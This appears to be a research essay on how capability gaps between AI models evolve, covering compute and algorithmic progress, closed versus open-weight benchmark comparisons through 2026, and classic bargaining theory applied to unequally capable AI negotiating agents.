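Most people who use AI pay to run models rather than train them, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a small budget catches up much faster when it is spent on running models than on training them. The price of running a model at a given level of performance had been falling at least ninefold a year. A tenfold cut in running costs lets a user run a model ten times larger, which in their analysis is worth a hundred times the training compute. A user with a fixed budget can therefore soon run the best model available, but no better one. This holds only if developers offer their best models, or smaller copies that perform as well, to everyone who can pay.

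Developers can also spend more at run time by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts. If something can check the answers, as software tests can, the success rate after k attempts often follows

log(success rate) ≈ a·k^b, with a and b negative

With invented values of −1 for a and −0.5 for b, one attempt succeeds 37% of the time, a hundred attempts 90% and ten thousand 99%. A rich user reaches 99% first, but a user whose budget grows more slowly will approach the same ceiling, so the success rate is meek in run-time compute as well. The number of nines in the success rate is again mighty. Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, but in practice extending them with more run-time compute has had sharply diminishing returns.

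These results hold for a single task. A larger budget can also pay for more copies of an agent working on more tasks at once, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* leaves open how much economic advantage that brings. A firm with a hundred times a rival's budget could send agents to a hundred times as many negotiations, even if each agent were no better than the rival's.

### Whether algorithmic progress is shared

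Both papers assume that every developer benefits equally from better algorithms. Their figure of a 2.8-fold improvement a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That paper used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. More recent benchmark work by Ho and colleagues suggests a sixfold reduction each year. If every developer shared that reduction, the follower would move at 66% of the leader's speed instead of 55%.

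Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the very largest models could have used more. Still, if algorithms matter this much, a small computing budget is less of a handicap than it seems, provided that the developers who have one can get the algorithms.

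The leading developers try to keep their algorithmic advances from spreading to rivals. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their figures. If he is right, some of Anthropic's algorithmic progress has stayed private.

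The theorems still hold if the leader keeps its algorithmic progress secret. A follower will approach the ceiling of any bounded measure as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even if only because hardware gets cheaper. But secrecy can delay this by decades. In the calculation behind the table, the leader reaches 95% success on one-hour tasks in year five. A follower that receives all of the leader's algorithmic progress reaches that level in year nine, one that receives half of it (on a log scale) in year 14, and one that receives none in year 38.

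Secrecy is probably far from total, because followers have many ways to learn from a leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. It cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. (The growth rates in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* imply about 14 months.) IFP thinks that distillation lets Chinese developers close half of that gap. ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more, since they can also read about new techniques and buy older training data at a discount.

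Developers have begun to close these channels. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from customers, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested for distillation by 90–99%. Hiding the reasoning does less to protect coding skills, because customers still see which files an agent edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those actions. Algorithmic progress may therefore spread quickly for some capabilities and slowly for others.

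Even a published method may help the largest developers most. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which switching to the Transformer had the same effect as using 6 times the compute in training runs of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times at about 10^17. The researchers extrapolated this to about 91 times at the scale where the Transformer first appeared. A follower that copies such a method benefits less from it until its own training runs grow. In the equations, this effect acts like a higher g_i, so it widens gaps for a time but does not turn a meek measure into a mighty one.

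Spending can also buy new algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. A leader that keeps the resulting discoveries to itself gains both bigger training runs and better methods from a larger budget. Its private spending then produces algorithms that rivals don't share, so the papers' predictions of convergence look too early.

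### The next five years

A theorem about the limit is little help in predicting the gap in any particular year. Every gap between a leader and a meek model that starts at zero has to widen before it closes. In the calculation, the gap on one-hour tasks peaks at 34 points after three and a half years, and the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at 47 points after almost five. People also tend to move to harder tasks as AI masters the easier ones, so the gap on the tasks they currently care about may stay wide even though the gap on each task eventually disappears.

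Spending still appears to be growing exponentially. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. These figures cover far more than training runs. Such growth cannot last indefinitely, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected it to slow by around 2029, as investors or chip factories reached their limits. If the leader in the table stopped increasing its budget after five years, its time horizon would stay at about 15 times the follower's instead of growing to hundreds of times.

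The pace of improvement also varies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models to show that the logarithm of perplexity, a form of loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Such an acceleration would bring the peak and the later convergence forward if others can copy it, but would first widen the gap if it stays inside OpenAI.

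For some dangerous capabilities, how long other developers take to reach them matters more than how far ahead the leader is. A model that can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon is a threat whether or not a better model exists. If algorithms are fully shared, a developer with a fixed budget can reach a threshold in year nine that the leader crosses in year five. Limits on chip sales to a rival would lengthen that delay without making it permanent. Governments could use the delay to prepare defences, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest using it to design safety procedures while only a few organisations have such models.

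## What measurements show about the spread from 2023 to 2026

The leading AI developers' best models became closer in capability between 2023 and 2026. The gap between those models and the best open-weight ones is less clear. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it was about six months in early 2026 and had hardly changed in two years, but other measures give estimates from two to nine months. The agents people use probably differ in capability far more than either comparison suggests, because many run on small, cheap or old models.

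### The leading models

Epoch AI took the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 168 models and counted the days from the release of each record-setting model to the release of the next. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the top spot, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

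These figures make the developers look more evenly matched than they were, because a model's lead also ends when its own developer releases a better one. OpenAI, for example, held the top spot for 194 days from September 2024, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error.

The scores themselves are better evidence that the leaders converged. In the data that Epoch AI used to study the pace of progress, GPT-4 was 6.6 ECI points ahead of Claude 2, Anthropic's flagship, at the end of July 2023. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.0 points ahead of OpenAI's best model and 4.1 ahead of Anthropic's. If five points roughly double the time horizon, the leader's time horizon fell from 2.5 times its nearest rival's to 1.3 times. The early scores are uncertain, with GPT-4's interval running from 115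 to 133.

A second index shows the same thing over a shorter period. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. In mid-June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index by four points. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the lead had shrunk to one point and that the top three models came from three different developers. Six developers had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. The firm used the same version of the index throughout, so new models caused this change.

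Paul Kedrosky's analysis of the ECI found a more dramatic narrowing, with the best model's margin over the 90th-percentile model falling from 26% in the early part of the data to 6%, as the economist Brad DeLong reported in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*. Both concluded that AI models are becoming a commodity. DeLong added that if having a lead made it easier to extend that lead, OpenAI would have used its lead and its huge number of users in mid-2023 to pull further ahead, which did not happen.

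The percentages mean little, because the ECI has no true zero. A ten-point lead is 10% of a score of 100 but under 7% of a score of 150, so the percentage falls as scores rise even if the lead stays the same. But the margin probably did shrink in points. If the early leader scored 126, as GPT-4 does, a 26% margin puts the 90th percentile at 100, which is 26 points lower. If the recent leader scored 159, a 6% margin is nine points.

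Some of that fall may come from the choice of models. The early entries include many small models, such as Falcon-7B, which scores about 90. The recent entries include several versions of the same model near the top, such as GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Pro, which score within a point of one another. Adding near-copies of the best model raises the 90th percentile even when no rival has improved.

### Open-weight models on the ECI

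Epoch AI has twice measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In October 2025, it plotted the best score from each kind of model from January 2023 onwards and measured the distance between the two lines. Open-weight models were 3.5 months behind on average (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap in score was 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

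The gap varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The second study covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI called this slightly larger than before. However, the half-month difference in lag is well within the first study's margin of error, and the two studies calculated their averages differently.

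The 8-point gap and the four-month lag are inconsistent. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15.5 points a year since April 2024, and at that pace 8 points take just over six months. The pace didn't pick up enough in early 2026 to explain the difference. From Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose at about 14 points a year, which would make the lag nearly seven months.

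The mismatch comes from how Epoch AI treats near-ties. It resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. A model can therefore count as having caught up when it is very probably still behind. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months, which fits the gap in points.

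The October study also counted near-ties as matches. The frontier rose by an average of about 12 points a year during the study period, so the study's 7-point gap equals about seven months. Measured this way, the lag was six or seven months in both studies and did not grow. By the five-point rule, the best closed model had about 2.6 times the time horizon of the best open-weight model in the first study and 3 times in the second.

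Revisions to the index can move these gaps by more than that. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 data, about 15 points below GPT-5, and 140.6 in the May 2026 data, 9 points below. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI had added test results and begun to give each model a single score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that the index now includes seven more benchmarks, so later gaps may not be comparable with those in either study.

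### The lag on other measures

Open-weight models look worse when measured by time horizon. The table uses METR's estimates, republished by Epoch AI, for models that each set a new open-weight record. The lag is the time since a closed model in METR's data first reached at least the same horizon.

| Open-weight model | Released | Its time horizon | Best closed model at the time | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
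| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | 22 minutes | 4.3 | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 39 minutes | 2.1 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 39 minutes | 1.5 | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 91 minutes | 2.9 | 5 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 42 minutes | 114 minutes | 2.7 | 5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 54 minutes | 137 minutes | 2.5 | 8 months |

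Open-weight models caught up quickly until DeepSeek-R1 and then fell further behind. The last rise in the lag, from five months to eight, is weak evidence of this, because Kimi K2 Thinking only just missed the 56 minutes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached in February 2025, and its confidence interval runs from 25 to 98 minutes. But the ratio doesn't depend on whether a model narrowly misses an earlier model's result, and it was also clearly higher from May 2025 than in January. Less than three weeks after Kimi K2 Thinking came out, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the ratio to more than 5.

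The Artificial Analysis index shows nearly the opposite trend. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones with the first closed model to get the same index score. The lag between the two peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. The smallest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

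DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind on this index, about six on time horizon, and only three and a half on the ECI, where no closed model had reached its score before September 2024. Each measure weights skills differently, so a model that catches up faster on some skills than on others can have a different lag on each measure.

Two more estimates fall within this range. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind on cybersecurity and later reduced this to four to seven months. The two ranges overlap, so the lag may have shrunk only slightly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the lag at 4.4 months.

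### What happened when the tests changed

In late 2026, the evidence seemed to become less favorable to open-weight models. Much of the apparent change came from new tests, and comparing versions of the Artificial Analysis index shows how.

On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and Kimi K2.6, one of the two best open-weight models, a score of 54. In June, the firm replaced version 4.0 of its index with version 4.1, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 55 and Kimi K2.6 a score of 43 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap doubled from 6 points to 12, though neither model had changed.

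According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 4.1 dropped a test of how well models follow instructions, replaced three others with newer versions and put more weight on agentic tasks. Kimi K2.6 was evidently weaker at these than at answering questions. The doubling therefore showed that open-weight models were further behind on agentic work than the earlier version had suggested, but it was not evidence that they were falling behind.

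In July, Moonshot, which had released the weights of its earlier Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 with a score of 57, three points below Claude Fable 5. The best open-weight models had scored 44 a month before on the same version of the index, so this one release closed most of the gap.

In October, the gap widened from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, the first built mostly on private data. Developers can train on public benchmark questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it better at anything else. Private questions prevent this. As noted earlier, there is some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, so one would expect a wider gap on private tests.

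However, version 5 changed much more than the share of private tests. Artificial Analysis removed four tests, including the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, and added harder ones in coding and science. It also kept only the hard part of a new physics test. Replacing easy tests with hard ones can widen gaps by itself, because two models that answer nearly every easy question correctly look equal until the questions get harder. The share of private tests had also been rising before version 5. According to an announcement archived by the newsletter The Code, it was 45% of the index in September, up from 40%.

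One could isolate the effect of privacy by taking a closed model and an open-weight model with equal scores on public tests and comparing them on private tests of the same difficulty. If the open-weight model did worse, the public tests had overstated its ability. The overnight jump doesn't show whether this happened, but it does suggest that July's 3-point gap was an underestimate.

Press reports in November 2026 put the lag at up to nine months, close to yaroslavvb's peak for December 2024. This would indicate a reversal if earlier estimates from the same tests had been shorter, but the index built mostly on private data had existed for only about a month, so it could measure the gap's size but not yet its trend. Open-weight models could trail by three months on easier public tests in July and by nine months on hard private tests in November without having lost ground in between.

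### The agents people use

Leaderboards compare the best models, usually at their best settings. An agent that buys office supplies or answers customers' questions may run on a much weaker model, because its owner pays for every task. Differences in capability between such agents therefore depend on which models people choose to run as well as on what developers can build.

Size alone can create a larger capability gap than the one between open and closed models. In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and, twelve days later, the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. They score 157.7 and 146.2 on the ECI. The 11.5-point difference is larger than the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models, and equals about nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The two Claude models that sold the same broken bike for $38 and $65 are 6.8 points apart.

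Small models are attractive because they are cheap. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) described Meta's Muse Ember as the cheapest model to score 36 on its index, level with Claude Haiku. Prices also differ among the best models. In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the index, while Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly lower, cost $1.80 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Someone who runs thousands of tasks a day has good reason to choose a cheaper model even if it sometimes does worse.

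The same model can also perform at several levels, depending on how long its user lets it reason. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning. The difference corresponds to more than three months of progress. The May 2026 data gives each model one score regardless of setting, so it no longer shows this part of the spread.

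Tools and hosting also create differences between agents. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, including the software that lets a model run commands and open files. But users give their agents different software, and an agent's intelligence can't make up for lacking access to a company's records. The firm has also started an index of endpoint accuracy, because the same open-weight model can give more accurate answers on one company's servers than on another's.

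The most capable systems may be out of reach. When Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points in June, nobody could use it, and the best available model scored 56. Epoch AI also warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety or competitive reasons. The systems outsiders can use therefore differ less in capability than the full set of systems that exist. If a developer uses an unreleased model for its own dealings, the gap between its agents and everyone else's is larger than any public index shows.

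By a rough calculation, capability could vary much more among the agents in use than among the leading developers' best models. In late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 4.3 points of one another on the ECI. Converted to time horizons by the five-point rule, their log spread is about 0.2. If agents ran in equal numbers on GPT-5.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, the log spread would be about 0.85, four times as large. The equal shares are invented, and a real estimate would need to weight each model and setting by use.

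The spread among agents in use could also change independently of the spread among the leaders. If a developer releases a better top model and most people keep their old agents, the spread in use grows even if rival developers' best models are about equally capable. If a cheap model improves and millions of people switch to it, the spread in use can shrink even as the frontier moves further ahead.

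### What is driving the changes

Open-weight developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute than the leaders. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

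General progress in algorithms explains only part of this. At the rates of 2.8-fold and sixfold a year given earlier, six months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4, not 11. Distillation, more efficient training methods that Moonshot developed itself, or tuning to the benchmarks could each account for much of the rest.

If distillation matters this much, the defences Anthropic and OpenAI have put up should lengthen the lag. Their effect will take time to show, because developers will still be releasing models trained on data collected before the defences for a while. The longer lags reported in November could be an early sign, but the tests changed at almost the same time, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

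US chip controls also widen the gap between open and closed models, though that is not their aim. They restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, where developers build most of the best open-weight models. The controls don't fully explain why open-weight developers use less compute. Nvidia makes the chips and faces no such limit, but Epoch AI estimates that it trained its open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra with 6.6 × 10^24 operations, about as many as the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Developers may have less reason to spend heavily on training a model they give away.

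The measures support different verdicts up to late 2026:

| Comparison | Verdict | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' best models, on the ECI | Narrowing | Early scores are very uncertain |
| Best model against the 90th percentile, on the ECI | Probably narrowing | The mix of models changed, and the percentages depend on an arbitrary zero |
| Open-weight against closed, on the ECI | Unclear, with little change | Revisions move the gap more than the reported trend does |
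| Open-weight against closed, by time horizon | Narrowing until January 2025, then widening | Few models and wide confidence intervals |
| Open-weight against closed, on Artificial Analysis's index before version 5 | Narrowing up to July 2026 | Developers may have tuned models to public tests |
| Open-weight against closed, on version 5 | Unclear, though the gap is wider than on earlier versions | No earlier results on the same tests |
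| Open-weight against closed, in cybersecurity | Probably narrowing | The two estimates overlap |
| Agents in use | Unclear | Needs data on which models and settings people run |

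## How bargaining theory divides gains between unequal parties

Standard bargaining theory has no variable for intelligence. As Segev, David and Lazar noted in *Some Have a Talent for Bargaining and Some Don't* (2008), most models let bargainers differ only in how much they value the object and how much they mind delay. A capability gap can still change a deal through five factors: what each side gets if talks fail, its bargaining power, its patience, its information and its mistakes. Some of these change the size of the surplus, and others change only how the two sides split it.

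### The disagreement point

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational bargainers should expect from a deal if they are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. He assumed that they would never settle for one deal if another was better for both. Changing the units of either party's payoff should make no difference, and neither should removing options that the parties would not have chosen. If the situation is the same from both sides, they should gain equally. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximises

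(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂)

Here x is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it gets at the disagreement point.

To prove this, Nash took the deal with the largest product and rescaled the payoffs so that each party gains 1 from it. No possible deal then offers a combined gain above 2, because some lottery between it and the first deal would have a larger product. All possible deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical region where the combined gain is at most 2. In that region, the only deal that meets the conditions gives each party a gain of 1, and removing the impossible deals doesn't change the choice.

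When the parties divide a sum of money T and value every dollar equally, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

x₁ = d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2

If two parties have 100 to divide and neither has anything to fall back on, each gets 50. If the stronger party can get 40 alone, a deal adds only 60 to what they would have without one. They split that surplus equally, so the stronger party gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the weaker party gets 30. If the stronger party could get more than 100 alone, there would be no deal.

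The weaker party can still benefit from its partner's greater capability if it also makes the joint project more valuable. If the total is 150 and the stronger party's fallback is still 40, the weaker party gets 55, compared with 50 when it splits a total of 100 with an equal partner. In general, the weaker party gains whenever the total rises by more than the stronger party's fallback does.

A more capable agent may also be able to make disagreement worse for the other side. Nash extended his theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Suppose one party can threaten an action that would leave it with −10 and the other party with −30. The formula then gives the threatening party 60 of the 100, even though it never carries out the threat. By this formula, a threat helps the party making it only if carrying it out would hurt the other party more.

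### Bargaining power

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped the condition that parties in identical situations must gain equally. The asymmetric Nash solution that results maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^a (x₂ − d₂)^(1−a)

where the weight a, between 0 and 1, is party 1's bargaining power. When the parties divide money, party 1 gets its fallback plus a share a of the surplus. With a weight of 0.7 and a fallback of 40, it gets 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82, and the weaker party gets 18.

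Kalai showed that bargaining with unequal weights is equivalent to equal bargaining among several copies of each party. For example, seven copies of one party and three of the other, all with an equal say, give the first party a weight of 0.7.

Bargaining power changes only how the surplus is divided. If the weaker party has no fallback and its bargaining weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the surplus would have to grow by two-thirds for that party to be no worse off.

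The weight describes the result but doesn't explain it. Any price between the limits corresponds to some weight. With the limits assumed earlier for the broken bike, sales at $65 and $38 correspond to seller weights of 0.7 and 0.16. A 70/30 split is also ambiguous, since it could come from a weight of 0.7 with no fallback, or from equal weights and a fallback of 40 for the party that gets 70.

A difference in attitudes to risk can also look like a difference in bargaining power. Suppose both parties have equal weights, but one values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less to it than the last. Nash's rule then gives this cautious party only a third of the 100. The economist Rasmusen explains intuitively why the split is equal when attitudes to risk are the same. Being tough wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share would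 lose more in a breakdown, so it has less reason to be tough, and the shares move back towards half.

### Patience

Patience is one possible source of bargaining power. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Each party has a discount factor δ, the value it puts today on getting the whole pie one round later. A party with δ = 0.9 values 0.9 of the pie now as much as all of it next round.

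Let x be the share that party 1 keeps when it proposes and y the share that party 2 keeps when it proposes. Each proposer offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving these gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53 of the total. If the second party's discount factor is 0.8 instead, the first proposer gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71. Part of that advantage comes from going first, since the more patient party gets about 0.64 when the less patient one makes the opening offer.

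The advantage of going first fades as offers come faster. In this example, the patient party's share approaches 0.68 whoever starts, the same share the asymmetric Nash solution gives a party with a weight of 0.68. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that alternating offers lead to the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

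They considered two sources of that pressure, impatience and the risk that talks break down, and the right disagreement point depends on which one applies. If the party that can get 40 alone would receive it after talks collapsed by accident, the 70/30 split holds. But if it can get the 40 only by choosing to walk out, and two very patient parties would otherwise split the 100 equally, its threat to leave is not credible because it already expects about 50. A better alternative may therefore not increase a party's share until it is worth more than the deal on offer.

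Rubinstein also considered a fixed cost per round instead of discounting. The party with the lower cost then gets everything if it proposes first, and everything except its own cost for one round if it proposes second. With 100 to divide and costs of 1 and 2 per round, the lower-cost party gets 100 or 99. Even a tiny difference in costs has this effect.

A capability gap could give either side the advantage of patience. A more capable agent might have other work to do while it waits, so it would lose less from delay. But it may also cost more to run or have more valuable uses for its time, so a small, cheap model could be more patient.

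In Rubinstein's model, the parties agree in the first round, so patience changes the division without wasting any of the surplus. If the stronger party becomes more patient, this can only hurt the weaker one. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds a game that the parties play with each other while they disagree, as a firm and a union might during a dispute. The model can then have several equilibria, including some with delay that wastes part of the surplus, even though both sides are rational and fully informed.

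### Information

Nash and Rubinstein assumed that each side knows what the other wants. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite considered a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap and any valuation within them could occur, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider subsidises the trade or someone takes part expecting a loss.

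Both sides gain by misrepresenting what the item is worth to them. A seller who overstates its worth to her gets a better price if the sale goes through. A bargaining procedure can reward honesty enough to make it worthwhile, but the rewards needed exceed the gains from the trade.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Each names a price, and they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of her value, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of his. A seller who values the object at $40 therefore asks for $51.67, while a buyer who values it at $60 offers $48.33, so they don't trade and lose the $20 surplus.

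Under these rules, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. As a result, 44% of beneficial deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is only 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure yields a larger total gain on average.

Both sides in this example bargain as well as anyone could, so making both agents more capable would not prevent the losses while their values stayed private. The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every beneficial trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) also found that efficient trade is sometimes possible when what people will pay depends on how rich they are. The original theorem assumes that it doesn't.

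A capability gap may make values less private, because a better agent can infer more from what the other side writes or has bought before. Suppose a seller has no use for an object, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the seller names one final price. The average gains depend on what the seller can infer:

| What the seller knows about the buyer's value | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
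|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range | $50 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Whether it is above or below $50 | $50 or $25 | $31.25 | $15.63 | $46.88 |
| The exact value | The buyer's full value | $50.00 | $0 | $50.00 |

Both sides gain when the seller can infer a little about what buyers will pay. The seller can offer $25 to buyers who would not have paid $50, and nobody pays more than before. Perfect inference produces the largest surplus, but the seller takes all of it. A small capability gap can therefore benefit the weaker party even though a large one can hurt it.

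Knowing what the other side wants also matters when there are several things to trade. In Nash's example, Bill has five objects, Jack has four, and neither has money. Swapping Bill's book for Jack's pen would gain Bill 8 units of utility and Jack 3. In Nash's solution, Bill gives the book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the pen, a toy and a knife, which gains Bill 12 and Jack 5. An agent that could search all 512 ways of exchanging the nine objects might find this deal when a weaker agent would have stopped at the book-for-pen swap. But if it was bargaining for Bill, it might propose the book and the whip for the same three objects, which gains Bill 16 and Jack only 2.

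Segev and colleagues built a model in which bargaining talent is the number of offers someone can make or refuse before giving up. They had watched 76 encounters between buyers and sellers at a shoe stall, an optician's and an electronics shop. The buyer accepted the first offer in 37 of them and walked away from it in another 26.

In one equilibrium of the model, sellers start at $100, come down to $50 and then go a little lower, and the most persistent finally ask $25. A patient buyer who values the object at $40 gets it for $25 from one of these sellers but gets nothing from a seller who gives up earlier. The seller's greater talent therefore benefits both. If the seller knew the buyer's value, talent would make no difference, because she could demand that amount at once.

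### Mistakes

A less capable agent may accept a deal that is worse for it than no deal. The classic models rule this out by assumption. Nash assumes that bargainers compare their own desires accurately, and Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that traders never take part if they expect to lose.

Suppose the bike owner's agent misjudges his $30 minimum and sells for $25. The owner loses $5, and the buyer, who values the bike at $80, gains $55. The total surplus is still $50, so the mistake changes only how it is divided.

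Other mistakes change the size of the surplus. If the bike were worth only $20 to the buyer but the buyer's agent paid $40 for it, the seller would gain $10, the buyer would lose $20, and the two together would be $10 worse off. An agent can also wrongly refuse a good offer, which loses the whole surplus.

A more capable opponent has a selfish reason to correct only some of these mistakes. If the seller's agent overestimates what the bike is worth to its owner and refuses every offer, both sides gain when the buyer's agent corrects it. But the buyer's agent has no selfish reason to point out that $25 is too low. Under the other four routes, a party that judges its own interests correctly can expect at least what it would get if talks failed. A party that misjudges its interests may end up with less than that.

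### When weakness is an advantage

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "weakness is often strength" because a party that cannot concede forces the other side to choose between conceding and losing the deal. He also denied that intelligence or skill in debate always helps a bargainer.

He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen proof of the bet, she can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. A buying agent whose directors have authorised only $16,000 and cannot meet again for months has the same advantage. A simple AI agent with a fixed price limit would have it too, as long as the other side could see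 the limit and knew that nobody would change it in time.

Limited understanding can also protect a bargainer, because a threat has no effect on someone who cannot understand it. A sophisticated negotiator may also find it hard to seem as stubborn as someone who really is.

If the committed party judges the other side's limit correctly, commitment changes only the division. But if the seller would not go below $17,000, the buyer's bet prevents a deal worth $3,000. Deals also fail when both sides commit to incompatible demands before learning of each other's commitment. Suppose two parties can each commit to demanding 70 of 100. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither commits, they get 50 each, and if both do, they get nothing. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits 40% of the time, talks fail 16% of the time, and each party averages 42,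 less than the 50 it would get if neither could commit.

Schelling also described ways to undo a commitment. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet. A bargainer can sometimes persuade an opponent that the opponent has misread its own commitment, or that the commitment allows a concession. A more capable agent would probably be better at such persuasion, so a fixed limit protects a simple agent only if the agent cannot be persuaded to abandon that limit.

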